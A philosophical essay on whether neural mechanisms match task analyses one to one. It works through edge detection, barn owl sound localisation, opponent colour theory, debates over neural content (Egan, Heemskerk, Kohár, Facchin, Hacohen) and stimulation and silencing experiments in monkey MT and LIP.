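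The evidence for the filter is fairly good. Cells in the retina have receptive fields that closely match the difference between a narrow Gaussian and a wide one, which has almost the same shape as ∇²G. Hugh Wilson and colleagues had also estimated the filters in human vision from experiments on what people can detect. In the filters that respond to steady patterns, the wide Gaussian was 1.75 times as wide as the narrow one. Marr and Hildreth calculated that the best ratio for imitating ∇²G is about 1.6, and judged that Wilson's method was too imprecise to tell the two shapes apart.

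The evidence for cells that detect zero-crossings is weaker. Marr and Hildreth argue mainly against an alternative, that simple cells calculate the second derivative themselves. They point out that this would need only three or four orientations, while simple cells divide orientation into about twelve. They also ask which cells would find the zero-crossings if simple cells calculated derivatives. But here they assume that some cells carry zero-crossings, which is part of what a content-isomorphic explanation has to show. They acknowledge that their model ignores simple cells' sensitivity to the direction of movement, and that they can't make firm predictions about later stages until someone finds out whether simple cells detect zero-crossings.

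Even if such cells exist, it isn't obvious that their content is "there is an edge here". Suppose the intensity rises in two steps, with four points at 2, four at 8 and four at 14. From the third point to the tenth, the second differences are

1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5.

There is a zero-crossing at each step, but also one in the middle of the flat stretch between them, where there is no edge. The values on either side of it (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5) are the same as those a step down from 8 to 2 would produce, so a cell that received only these values would respond to both in the same way. The image-processing guide *Zero Crossing Detector* therefore recommends thinking of the method as detecting some sort of feature rather than edges specifically. In a passage that Shagrir and Bechtel quote, Marr also writes of zero-crossings that "We have no right to call these edges" unless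 we can explain why.

### Mirroring the visual field

Shagrir and Bechtel think Marr's explanation lies outside the brain. In our world, the light reflected from a scene tends to change sharply at object boundaries. We can describe these changes mathematically as zero-crossings of a second derivative, and the visual system finds edges by calculating these zero-crossings. On this view, the calculation suits the task because it mirrors a relation in the visual field. Shagrir's *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2010) describes this as a similarity between the relations among the representing cells and those among the things they represent. Shagrir imagines a world in which reflectance changes sharply all across the surfaces of objects. The same cells could perform the same calculation there, but the results would be a poor guide to where objects end.

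Shagrir and Bechtel give a similar account of depth perception. To judge depth from the slight difference between the two eyes' views, the visual system has to match the features in one view with those in the other. If each eye sees four features, there are sixteen possible pairs and only four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed two rules: each feature has at most one match, and the difference between the views varies smoothly almost everywhere. The first rule works because a point on a surface can be in only one place at a time. The second works because most surfaces are fairly smooth, and it would fail in a world full of spiky objects.

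This explains why a mechanism succeeds, but it doesn't require separate components for separate contents. A system that blurs first and one that uses the combined filter mirror the visual field equally well.

Rumana also doubts that mirroring explains why a mechanism fits its task. Shagrir and Bechtel sometimes express the view as an identity, meaning that the same mathematical description applies to the task and the mechanism. Rumana objects that finding zero-crossings is only one way to find edges. John Canny's edge detector, which engineers now often prefer, uses a different method. Zero-crossings also tend to miss rounded edges and pick up glare. Marr and Hildreth chose the Laplacian partly because it saves computation, which would not matter to a system with unlimited resources. The best solution depends on a system's limits, and the identity view doesn't specify which solution a mechanism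 has to match.

Shagrir and Bechtel can partly answer this, because they say their account also covers shortcuts that work only most of the time. A shortcut works as well as it does because it captures a real relation between a cue and an outcome, so missed edges and false alarms are compatible with mirroring. But this doesn't help with the other objection, since Canny's method also captures a real relation between intensities and edges.

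Rumana also questions the evidence. Researchers concluded that certain retinal cells detect edges partly because those cells respond strongly to edges. Marr then designed a possible circuit for the cells partly by asking what would detect edges. If we infer the task from the mechanism and the mechanism from the task, it is not surprising that they seem to fit. Kay, Bonnen and colleagues (2023), in *Tasks and their role in visual neuroscience*, note that many early physiologists recorded from anaesthetised animals, which could not perform any task the experimenters set. They add that even an awake observer may not be doing the task the experimenter intended.

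This concern seems to apply more to the zero-crossing cells than to the filter. Marr and Hildreth say that measurements of human vision helped make their theory possible, but they derived the Gaussian from general requirements on blurring, and the measured ratio of 1.75 could have been far from 1.6. Nothing comparable tests whether simple cells carry zero-crossings.

### How a barn owl locates a sound

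Rumana recommends studying a case in which we can describe the task and the mechanism independently. In experiments by Eric Knudsen, Masakazu Konishi and others, a barn owl sits on a perch in complete darkness. A speaker straight ahead plays a sound to make the owl face forwards, then a second speaker plays a sound from the left or right. The owl gets food for turning to face the second speaker. Barn owls can't move their eyes, so they turn their heads, usually to within one or two degrees of the speaker. The experimenters can decide what counts as a correct response without knowing anything about the owl's brain.

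*Anatomy's role in mechanistic explanations of organism behaviour* (Dewey 2024), which Rumana published under the surname Dewey, traces the signal through the owl. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left, and the size of this interaural time difference (ITD) depends on the sound's direction. In each ear, different frequencies vibrate different parts of a tapered membrane. Hair cells along the membrane turn the vibrations into voltage changes, and nerve fibres turn those into spikes timed to the peaks of the sound wave. The spikes travel to the nucleus magnocellularis, a cluster of cells on each side of the brain. By this stage the owl has discarded information about loudness, which it doesn't need for this task, and kept the timing.

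The cells in each nucleus magnocellularis show when the sound reached the ear on the same side. The direction of the sound depends on the difference between these two times, so neither nucleus carries it alone. If we want a single component for this content, it has to be the pair of nuclei.

The next stage represents the time difference as a position. Fibres from the two sides enter the nucleus laminaris from opposite surfaces, and the cells between them fire most when signals from both ears arrive together. The psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed an arrangement of this kind in 1948, long before anyone had mapped the owl's. If the sound is straight ahead, the two signals enter the nucleus at the same time and meet in the middle. A signal takes about 200 microseconds to cross the nucleus, so if the one from the right ear has a head start of 66 microseconds, it travels for 133 microseconds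 before they meet, and the other travels for 67. They meet about two-thirds of the way across from the right ear's side, and the cells there fire most.

A sound wave has many peaks, so a peak from one ear can also coincide with the wrong peak from the other. At a frequency of 8 kilohertz, the peaks are 125 microseconds apart, so a true delay of 66 microseconds also produces a phantom delay of 66 + 125 = 191 microseconds. At 6 kilohertz, the peaks are 167 microseconds apart, so the phantom delay is different. Only the true delay shows up at every frequency. In the external nucleus of the inferior colliculus, a region of the midbrain, cells combine the signals from all frequencies, and the strongest position suppresses the rest.

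A pure tone has only one frequency, so this method can't remove its phantoms. Kourosh Saberi and colleagues found in 1999 that owls turn towards phantom sources when they hear pure tones. This is good evidence that the cells carry the direction of the sound and that the owl uses this information, because the mechanism predicts a specific mistake and the owl makes it. It doesn't show a causal match in the strict sense, because changing the sound affects every stage, while an intervention would change one stage directly.

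The signal then goes to the optic tectum, which contains another map of space, and on to groups of midbrain cells that specify how far to turn the head left, right, up or down. A source further to the side produces a higher firing rate, which makes the neck muscles contract more strongly and turns the head further.

Two of the published figures for this system disagree. Both papers give 66 microseconds as the delay for a sound 30 degrees to the right. Rumana also reports a formula from a 1981 paper by Andrew Moiseff and Konishi, with the direction in degrees and the ITD in microseconds:

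direction = 0.38 × ITD − 0.54

According to this formula, a delay of 66 microseconds corresponds to 24.5 degrees, and a direction of 30 degrees requires a delay of about 80 microseconds. The 5.5-degree discrepancy is several times larger than the owl's usual error, so the two figures can't both be accurate for the same owl and the same sound. The delay varies with head size and somewhat with frequency, which might account for some of the difference. The circuit works the same way whichever figure is right.

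### Ten parts for one direction

Dewey counts ten working parts between the sound and the owl's response: the head (whose width creates the delay), the membranes, the hair cells, the nerve fibres, the two auditory nuclei, the region that removes phantoms, the midbrain cells that control turning, the muscles, and the movement itself. Almost all of them carry information about the sound's direction in some form, so if the task analysis has a single content for direction, that content does not pair with a single component.

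The same hair cells also carry several properties of a sound. They carry its direction by the difference in timing between the two ears, its frequencies by which cells are active, and its loudness by how much the cells' voltage changes. Dewey thinks this is unusual, and that many other mechanisms use different parts for different properties.

We could try to save the one-to-one match by dividing the contents more finely. The nucleus magnocellularis on each side might represent when the sound reached one ear, the nucleus laminaris the difference between these times, and the midbrain cells how far to turn. This analysis is reasonable and fits several of the stages well. But the nerve fibres also carry arrival times, and the optic tectum repeats the map in the region before it. These stages differ more in the form in which they carry a content than in which content they carry.

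The number ten also depends on what counts as a part. Dewey includes a part only if it puts information into a new physical, spatial or temporal form, or discards information that the owl no longer needs. This rule leaves out the optic tectum and several other regions that appear in most descriptions of the system. It also guarantees that counting the parts will largely mean counting the times the owl re-encodes the same information.

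Rumana argues that a much simpler device could do the task. It has a microphone on each side of a block that can rotate. Whichever microphone picks up the sound first starts a motor that turns the block towards the sound, and the other microphone stops the motor. If the motor runs at the right speed, the block ends up facing the source. This device has only two working parts, the pair of microphones and the pair of motors. It would be hard to build at the size of an owl's head, because turning 30 degrees in 66 microseconds requires more than 1,200 revolutions a second. Still, it shows that the task itself doesn't require a map of space or ten stages.

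To explain why the owl's mechanism has ten parts, Rumana argues that a mechanism fits its task by satisfying constraints. Some apply to any system that does the task, and others only to the particular animal. An owl has to decide between many possible actions, and Rumana suggests that this requires the direction of the sound to be available in a small group of cells on one side of the brain. But the information starts out in the relation between the source and both ears and ends up in the position of the whole head. Rumana proposes that the owl can only concentrate or spread out the information gradually, with six parts to concentrate it and four to spread it out again.

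Rumana calls this proposal speculative and uses it mainly to illustrate what it would mean for a mechanism to satisfy constraints. The claim that information can only move gradually needs support other than the ten steps it is supposed to explain. Otherwise the proposal has the same problem as Marr's circuit, where the mechanism helped define the standard it then met.

The owl also gives Shagrir and Bechtel some support. Positions across its nucleus laminaris follow the same order as directions in space, which is a clear case of mirroring. This mirroring helps explain why that stage is useful, though Rumana is right that it doesn't explain the number of stages.

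### Opponent colours

In both cases, researchers could describe the task in terms of things outside the animal. Colour is harder because the contents come from how things look to people. The German physiologist Ewald Hering observed that we can see a reddish yellow (orange) or a reddish blue (purple), but never a reddish green or a bluish yellow. He concluded that colours depend on three pairs of opposites: red and green, blue and yellow, and black and white. A unique hue is a red, green, blue or yellow that seems to contain no trace of the others. According to Hering, we can describe any hue by how red or green and how blue or yellow it is, and the visual system has a process for each pair.

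Opponent-colour theory combines a claim about how colours look with a claim about the brain, and either could be true without the other. The claim about the brain is that it has one component for the balance between red and green, which is at zero when we see a pure yellow or a pure blue, and another for the balance between blue and yellow. This is very close to a one-to-one match between colour contents and parts of the brain.

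In the 1950s, the psychologists Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson developed a method called hue cancellation to measure these balances. They might show someone an orange light and have the person add green light until the mixture looked neither reddish nor greenish. The amount of green needed measured how red the original light was, and what remained was a unique yellow. English speakers find this easy and largely agree about the result.

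*Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* explains how these judgements translate into an equation. The three types of cone respond most to long, medium and short wavelengths, and we can call their responses L, M and S. A light is a unique yellow when a weighted sum of these is zero:

w₁L + w₂M + w₃S = 0

Experimenters estimate the weights from people's settings. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weights are 1, −2 and 1. Then a yellow light with L = 10, M = 5 and S = 0 is in balance, because 10 − 10 + 0 = 0.

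If Hering was right about the brain, there should be cells that combine the cone signals with these weights. In the 1960s, physiologists found cells in the thalamus that some wavelengths excite and others inhibit, and many people took them to be Hering's opponent processes. *From pictures to reality* (2023) still describes hue cancellation and these cells as having eventually validated the theory.

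But the cells' comparisons don't match Hering's pairs. In 1984, Andrew Derrington, John Krauskopf and Peter Lennie measured how cells in the thalamus of macaque monkeys combine signals from the cones. Most of the colour-sensitive cells fell into two groups. One compared L with M, and the other compared S with L and M together. Changing a light along the first dimension makes it look more pinkish red or more bluish green, and changing it along the second makes it look more violet or more yellowish green. *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells* cites several later studies as confirming that the early stages of colour vision do not correspond to Hering's pairs.

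This rules out a one-to-one match in the thalamus, at least if cells or types of cell are the components. It doesn't show that Hering was wrong about how colours look. In the example, the cells that compare L with M have a value of 10 − 5 = 5 for the yellow light, so they are not in balance when red and green are. But a later stage could still calculate the balance from the signals it receives:

1.5(L − M) + [S − (L + M)] + 0.5(L + M) = L − 2M + S

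For the yellow light this is 7.5 − 15 + 7.5 = 0. The cells in the thalamus therefore carry all the information about Hering's pairs but divide it up differently, just as the sum-and-difference network does with the intensities of the two lights.

Cells that match Hering's pairs might still exist further along, in the cortex. Cleo Stoughton and Bevil Conway reported in 2008 that groups of colour-sensitive cells in the macaque's visual cortex seemed to favour the unique hues. Conway later changed his mind. In *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Bohon, Hermann, Conway and colleagues (2016) suggest that unique hues may be learned and may depend on later stages of processing. Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022) review the evidence in *Hering’s opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, and report that the cells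 in these regions cover the range of colours fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards warm ones.

### Are the four hues special?

If no cells match the unique hues, perhaps the list of contents is wrong. Conway and colleagues argue that hue cancellation can't test the list, because the experimenter chooses red, green, blue and yellow as the standards before anyone makes a judgement. In 2014, Jenny Bosten and Alex Boehm tried other standards, asking people to rate colours as mixtures of teal, purple, orange and lime. People did this as reliably as with the four unique hues.

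Conway and colleagues also tested the theory with the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon who don't grow up learning about primary colours. Their language has a word close to "red" and a word that covers green, but no generally agreed word for yellow. Participants saw thirty chips ranging from red through orange, brown and yellow to green, and chose the one that was least red and least green. If unique yellow is built into human vision, people should tend to choose it whether or not they have a word for it. The 21 English speakers mostly chose the same few yellow chips, but the 58 Tsimane' speakers made a much wider range of choices. Those who also spoke Spanish, and so knew the word *amarillo* (yellow), converged on yellow no more than the others did.

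Some participants may have misunderstood the question. Of the 40 Tsimane' participants whose answers the experimenters could check, nine chose a chip that they had earlier called red or green. The difference between the groups remained when the experimenters excluded these nine. But Tsimane' speakers also varied more in which chips they considered the best red and the best green, which could explain some of the spread in their choices of a chip that was neither red nor green.

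An earlier study by Delwin Lindsey, Angela Brown and Ryan Lange points the other way. They asked Somali speakers to find a yellow with no red or green in it, and got results similar to those for English speakers. Conway and colleagues reply that this question mentions yellow, so it can't show that people would single out yellow without being prompted. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why Somali and English speakers agree so closely on which yellow is pure.

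There is also one piece of evidence from human brain recordings, a 2017 finding by Lewis Forder and colleagues that an electrical response measured at the scalp peaks slightly earlier for unique hues than for others. Conway and colleagues think this might reflect how people name and categorise colours rather than how the visual system encodes them, since the participants were English speakers. In any case, an earlier peak wouldn't show that there is one component for red and green and another for blue and yellow.

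Conway and colleagues suggest that the four hues are special because of how people in industrialised societies use and teach colour. On a related view, utility-based coding, cells encode light efficiently by comparing signals from the cones, and how people divide up colours depends on what is useful to them. Defenders of Hering can point out that his scheme describes appearance well, and *From pictures to reality* notes that several of the most widely used colour systems derive at least partly from it. But a good system for describing colours could be compatible with many different arrangements of cells.

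The issue is still open. In a May 2026 conference presentation, *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues describe Hering's theory as influential and the neural mechanisms of colour appearance as not fully understood. Physiologists eventually found counterparts to Helmholtz's three components, but after decades of searching nobody has found cells that match Hering's pairs.

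## Whether content does any explaining

Suppose physiologists one day find cells that match Hering's pairs. They could describe how signals from the cones affect these cells and how these cells affect others. They would probably add that the cells represent how red or green a light looks. If this addition explains nothing that the causal description doesn't, the carrying condition is unnecessary to the explanation, and a content-isomorphic explanation is just a causal description with helpful labels.

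### Egan: content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks contents are labels of this kind, though useful ones. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out her argument in order to answer it. Slightly simplified, it goes:

1. Content explains a capacity only if it belongs to the "theory proper", as opposed to the informal commentary that scientists add.
2. It belongs to the theory proper only if scientists use it to tell one kind of internal state from another, and only if some natural relation, such as a causal one, settles what the content is.
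3. Scientists actually tell internal states apart by the mathematical functions they compute.
4. No natural relation picks out a single content, so scientists choose one partly for convenience.
5. Therefore content does not explain the capacity.

The third premise fits Marr and Hildreth's filter. Egan points out in *How to Think about Mental Content* that the filter would compute the same function, ∇²G * I, if it were part of an auditory system or if light behaved differently. It would be the same device, though its inputs would no longer represent light intensities.

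Her other example is a theory of reaching by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, in which the brain works out where the hand and the target are relative to the eyes, then subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (10, 5) and the target at (30, 25), the hand has to move by (20, 20). A sailor who knows where the ship and some buried treasure are relative to the home port can find a course by the same subtraction. Egan accepts that the inputs to such a mechanism represent vectors and that its output represents their difference. She calls this mathematical content and thinks the theory needs it, but she excludes "cognitive contents", such as hands and edges.

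To support the fourth premise, Egan imagines a visual mechanism whose states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physically identical mechanism has states that vary with shadows, which helps its owner see. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. No natural fact makes this description worse than "edges", but readers on Earth would find it less helpful.

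In Egan's account of vision, the theory proper includes the mathematics, the algorithm, the vehicles, and facts about the environment, such as the fact that sharp changes in intensity at several scales usually come from physical boundaries. Shagrir uses very similar facts to explain why a computation suits its task. For Egan, cognitive contents form a "gloss" that connects the theory proper to the capacity we wanted to understand. When the filter responds to a shadow in dim light, it computes the same function as always, and we call the result a mistake only because we expected it to find edges.

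Much of a content-isomorphic explanation would still hold if this argument were right. The intensity network and the sum-and-difference network produce the same output by different steps, and this difference is real because algorithms belong to what Egan calls the theory proper. We could still pair each quantity in the calculation with a component. But the units of the intensity network would represent only the numbers 7 and 4. Saying that these numbers are the brightnesses of lights rather than the weights of parcels would be a gloss.

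Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* defends the same combination of real vehicles and convenient contents. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that the combination is unstable, because neuroscientists can't identify vehicles without assigning contents. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something in the experiment, such as the onset of a cue. If the match is poor, they may revise their idea of the vehicle, for example by considering the timing of spikes instead of their rate, or a population of neurons instead of a single cell. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe the vehicles in purely causal terms, but they think it would be arbitrary to exclude the contents that scientists needed to develop it.

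Egan could reply that how we find something need not be part of what it is. Their description of the practice still matters for the one-to-one claim. If researchers keep adjusting what they count as the vehicle until it correlates with a chosen content, it is not very surprising that each content turns out to have a vehicle.

Another option is to give content a scientific role without treating it as a property of the brain. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* compares neuroscientists to someone who finds a computer on a beach. The finder can treat its electrical states as 1s and 0s and so use logic as a model of its wiring. Neuroscientists similarly use contents to match parts of a model to parts of the brain. On this view, a content-isomorphic explanation is a model whose parts we can match to the parts of a mechanism, and it can succeed or fail whether or not those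 parts really represent anything.

### Two kinds of face cell

Heemskerk accepts Egan's standard for what counts as explanatory and argues that some contents meet it. The test case is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of how macaque monkeys recognise faces.

Chang and Tsao marked landmarks, such as points along the hairline, on images of 200 faces. They then used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most from one face to another. The first combination for shape involved the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They kept 25 dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance, which includes skin texture and colour. Any face can then be described by 50 numbers.

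They recorded from individual cells while monkeys looked at faces with randomly chosen values on these dimensions. They worked out each cell's axis, a direction in the 50-dimensional space, by averaging the faces that made the cell fire. The cell's response depended on the dot product of the face and the axis, which we get by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results.

Suppose there were only two dimensions for shape and two for appearance, and a face had the values (2, 1, 3, 0). A cell with the axis (1, 0.5, 0, 0) would give 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, whatever the last two values were. A cell with the axis (0, 0, 0.5, 1) would give 1.5, whatever the first two were.

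Cells that respond mainly to shape were most common in two neighbouring patches of the temporal lobe, the middle lateral and middle fundus, while cells that respond mainly to appearance were most common in the anterior medial patch. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face a monkey was seeing very accurately from about 200 cells.

Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao's two kinds of cell are a counterexample to Egan's third premise. Both kinds compute a dot product, so the function doesn't distinguish them. Their location doesn't either, because each area contains some cells of the other kind. Chang and Tsao distinguish them by whether they encode shape or appearance, which is a difference in content.

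An obvious reply is that taking the dot product with one axis is a different function from taking it with another. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle explains why the axes have the values they do, and that the numbers would seem arbitrary if we didn't mention the features of faces. But Egan's theory proper already includes facts about what a cell's activity reliably varies with, and these seem to supply the missing explanation. Heemskerk responds that such facts are too numerous to explain anything. Faces tend to occur with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising faces. What the cell represents is more limited, because it must be something that earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode.

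This is a good answer to Egan's fourth premise, since it gives a reason for preferring some contents to others that doesn't depend on what readers find convenient. It doesn't fully answer the example of the two planets, where everything inside the head is the same and only the surroundings differ. Limits on detection and decoding therefore can't determine whether the content is edges or shadows.

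Heemskerk also needs to show that a change in content would change the system. In a thought experiment, all faces become flat but emit distinctive sounds, and the cells that encoded shape come to encode sound. The monkey either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them in a new way, and Heemskerk counts both as changes to the system. But the signals that reach the cells have changed too, so Egan could say that the new signals explain the new behaviour, whatever we take the cells to represent.

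If Heemskerk is right, carrying is a real condition that some cells meet, but the contents would often be unfamiliar. Heemskerk thinks saying that these cells represent faces is only a gloss, because Chang and Tsao defined "shape" precisely but not "face". The average cell was sensitive to about six of the 50 dimensions, so an analysis with 50 contents doesn't match individual cells, though one with a content for shape and another for appearance matches two types of cell fairly well.

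### Kohár: content lies outside the mechanism

In *Neural Machines* (2023), Matej Kohár draws on the theory of mechanisms, rather than the practice of computational modelling, to argue that content is not constitutively relevant to a cognitive phenomenon on any viable theory of content. Something is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it is part of what makes up that phenomenon, as a valve's opening is part of the heart's pumping.

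A 2018 talk, *Mechanisms and representations don't mix*, applies two tests to the question of whether content does any explaining. The first is locality, which requires the parts of a mechanism to be where the phenomenon is and to act while it is happening. The second is Craver's test of mutual manipulability, which requires that changing either the part or the phenomenon changes the other.

Kohár applies them to teleosemantics, the theory that a state's content depends on what natural selection shaped it to do. On this theory, a frog's brain state represents food because similar states helped the frog's ancestors catch food. Those events happened long ago and outside the frog, so the content isn't local. Kohár compares having such content to being a widower, which depends on what happened to a man's spouse and can't be determined by examining him.

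Content also fails the other test. Changing how the frog catches a fly today can't change what its ancestors ate, so it can't change the content that this history fixes. To test whether changing the content changes the behavior, we would have to change the content without changing the physical state that carries it, and then the frog would behave just as before.

Kohár extends the argument to other theories of content. If a cell's content depends on how probable various stimuli are when it fires, then it depends on more than the present occasion. If content depends on a resemblance between the brain and its surroundings, the surroundings partly determine it. Resemblance does better on manipulability, because changing the brain state can change both the resemblance and the behaviour. Kohár makes an exception for brain areas that represent other parts of the brain or body, since both the area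 and what it represents may then lie within the phenomenon.

If this is right, we can keep the graph of components and the causal arrows between them, but the contents matched to those components explain nothing about how the mechanism works. We are left with only the claim that the contents and the components have the same structure.

Whether content helps explain anything depends largely on what we want to explain. We can explain how an owl's neck muscles contract without mentioning anything outside its body, but to explain how the owl manages to face the speaker, we have to mention the speaker. Heemskerk likewise recommends looking for content in explanations of capacities that concern the outside world, such as recognising faces. A defender of content can therefore accept that content isn't part of the mechanism and still hold that it helps explain why the mechanism succeeds. Kohár's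 argument works best against people who treat contents as working parts, a view that content-isomorphic explanations can easily suggest.

### Facchin: looking for maps in the brain

Some mechanists think a certain kind of content can be a working part. The layout of a street map determines both what the map represents and where someone who follows it ends up. If brain states are like maps, the physical structure that causes behaviour also gives them their content. These mechanists therefore use such states, called "structural representations", to explain cognition.

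If structural representations are parts of mechanisms, we should be able to observe them. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin argues that nobody has. The argument uses four conditions for structural representations from Paweł Gładziejewski, who defends them. The vehicle's parts must match its target's parts one to one and preserve some relation among them. This similarity must guide action, so that a better match makes success more likely. The vehicle must be able to guide action even when the target is absent, and the system must be able to detect its errors.

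A single cell's response fails the first condition because neuroscientists have no accepted way to divide it into parts that stand for the parts of a stimulus. Few would say, for example, that the first spike stands for the left end of a line and the second for the right.

The primary visual cortex and the areas that register touch look more promising, because neighbouring cells in them respond to neighbouring places in the visual field or on the body. But Facchin argues that the brain doesn't use this layout. If we moved the cells but kept all their connections, the animal should behave as before. In 2016, Hartmann and colleagues gave rats a ring of infrared sensors that sent signals to the touch area of the cortex. The arrangement of the connections matched the body map in only some of the rats. All the rats learned to find infrared lights with a high success rate, though those with the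 matching arrangement learned faster. Facchin doesn't think this difference in speed is enough to satisfy the second condition.

The rat's hippocampus avoids this problem because its supposed map depends on which cells tend to activate which others, not on where the cells are. But its "place cells", which fire when the rat is in a particular location, also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. Facchin thinks nearly all cells respond to several things in this way, so the parts of the map don't match the parts of the world one to one.

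Another suggestion is that the whole range of states a brain area can be in resembles the range of things it responds to. Facchin objects that these states never exist together. A cell can't fire at five and forty spikes a second at once, so the states can't be parts of a single vehicle.

Mechanists must then give up either the claim that neuroscience explains by appealing to representations or the claim that its explanations are mechanistic.

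This argument is a problem for separateness if components are individual cells, but it is less convincing if they are directions in activity space. In the sum-and-difference network, the directions for the two intensities both have values at the same moment, so the objection about states that never coexist doesn't apply. Using this reply for a brain would require showing that later stages read those directions.

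A content-isomorphic explanation also doesn't require components to resemble what they represent, as maps do. A cell could represent an edge the way a smoke alarm represents smoke, by responding when the edge is present, and Facchin agrees that neuroscientists usually describe single cells this way. But an alarm's sound doesn't resemble smoke, so mechanists who accept such contents lose their account of how content can have causal effects, and they face Kohár's objection again.

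### Hacohen: content relative to an explanation

Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, makes content depend on explanation from the start. Many philosophers agree that a state represents something if its function is to track it. They usually take a state's function to depend on its history. Hacohen instead uses Cummins's account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to an analysis of a larger system. A neural component x represents X, relative to an explanation of what a system can do, if

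1. x is capable of tracking X, and
2. the explanation is adequate and appeals to x's capacity to track X.

One example is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we turn our heads. When the head turns, fluid in the canals of the inner ear lags behind and pushes on a flexible structure called the cupula. This bends hair cells, which change the firing rate of a nerve. The rate therefore varies with the speed of the head, but also with the speed of the fluid, the position of the cupula and the state of the hair cells. According to Hacohen, the nerve represents the speed of the head because the standard explanation of the reflex appeals to that speed. If a particular person's nerve fails to track the speed of the head, it misrepresents, because it doesn't do what nerves of that type do in the explanation.

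The same nerve might have a different content in a different explanation. Hacohen accepts this but denies that scientists can assign whatever contents they like, because the component has to track what it is said to represent and the explanation has to be good. On this view, content is more than a gloss because the explanation depends on it, but components don't have contents independently of all explanations.

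This proposal sensibly implies that the sum unit in the sum-and-difference network represents nothing relative to the task of producing the verdict. The unit tracks total brightness, but it has no effect on the verdict, so no good explanation of the verdict will appeal to it.

On this view, a content-isomorphic explanation could be true, but only relative to a particular capacity and an explanation of it. Two contents could share a component in different explanations without violating separateness in either. Hacohen deliberately doesn't define what makes an explanation adequate, which leaves a risk of circularity. If we judge a task analysis adequate because its contents match the components, we can't use its adequacy to show that the components have those contents. We need some other evidence that the system uses what a component tracks.

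### Decoding information and using it

Researchers often find out what a component tracks by fitting a statistical model to its activity, a method called decoding. Lee de-Wit and colleagues objected in 2016 that this treats the experimenter as the receiver of the signal, when the question is what the rest of the brain can receive.

Heemskerk illustrates the difference with an imaginary cell that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. A physiologist could distinguish the colours from these rates. But if the cells that receive its signals respond to any rate above 50 as though it were 50, the brain can't use this cell to tell them apart. In 2018, Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues found evidence of this difference, as only some of the information they could decode from brain activity was related to people's behaviour. Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao mostly showed what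 researchers can decode from face cells, and that their hypothesis about what the brain decodes needs further testing.

Researchers can test such a hypothesis directly by intervening on the cells, as they also do with the units of artificial networks. The results can be very different, as two experiments on how monkeys judge motion show.

### Stimulating area MT

The middle temporal area (MT) is a region of visual cortex where most cells respond best to motion in a particular direction. Cells tuned to similar directions lie close together, so a weak electric current can activate a group of cells with mostly similar tuning.

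Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome used this arrangement in experiments they published in 1990. Monkeys watched a patch of moving dots for a second, then reported the direction of motion by looking at one of two lights. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random, and the researchers made the task harder by reducing the proportion that moved together. In each experiment, they put an electrode into a group of cells and placed the dots in the cells' receptive field. The dots that moved together went either in the cells' preferred direction or in the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, the researchers stimulated the cells with a current of 10 microamps while the dots were visible.

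Stimulation made the monkeys more likely to report the direction the cells preferred, as if more of the dots had been moving that way. In a larger set of 139 experiments, published in 1992, stimulation had a significant effect in 89. In 86 of those, it shifted the monkeys' choices towards the preferred direction.

The experimenters changed one stage without changing the stimulus, which provides the kind of evidence that was missing for the barn owl. The result supports both carrying and the causal match, since what the cells track predicts how the judgement will change. In 1994, Salzman and Newsome let monkeys choose between eight directions. When the dots and the current signalled different directions, the monkeys tended to choose one or the other rather than a direction in between. This suggests that later stages pick the strongest signal in MT instead of averaging the signals, which decoding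 MT's activity could not have shown.

Egan could accept all of this. The cells' activity varies with motion in a certain direction, other cells compare it with activity for other directions, and the result controls the eyes. The experiment shows that the brain uses the signal, but it does not show that the word "represents" adds anything to this description. The experiment does limit which contents we can reasonably assign, so the choice depends less on convenience than her fourth premise suggests.

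### Silencing area LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a region of the parietal lobe whose cells respond before eye movements. When a monkey judges the direction of moving dots, many of these cells gradually raise or lower their firing as if they were adding up the evidence, and their firing predicts the monkey's choice. If a task analysis has a box for accumulated evidence, these cells seem an ideal match for it.

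Leor Katz and colleagues tested this in 2016. They trained monkeys to judge the overall direction of seven brief pulses of motion shown over about a second. They recorded from MT and LIP and silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. LIP activity was strongly correlated with the monkeys' choices, and MT activity only weakly. But silencing MT greatly impaired the monkeys' judgements, while silencing LIP had no measurable effect on their accuracy. The drug was evidently working in LIP, because it changed which target the monkeys preferred in another task that let them choose freely.

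The monkeys could make their decisions without LIP, even though it was the area from which those decisions were easier to decode. Katz and colleagues concluded that the signals in LIP are not critical for making these decisions and may reflect a secondary process. On Hacohen's account, LIP would then not represent the accumulated evidence relative to an explanation of the monkeys' accuracy, even if its activity tracks that evidence well.

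Later experiments complicate this conclusion. Yang Zhou and David Freedman reported in 2019 that silencing LIP did impair monkeys' decisions about motion, and that the impairment was greater when the moving dots, rather than the eye-movement targets, were in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells serve. They argued that Katz and colleagues had mainly tested LIP's role in choosing where to look, while LIP contributes more to evaluating what the animal sees.

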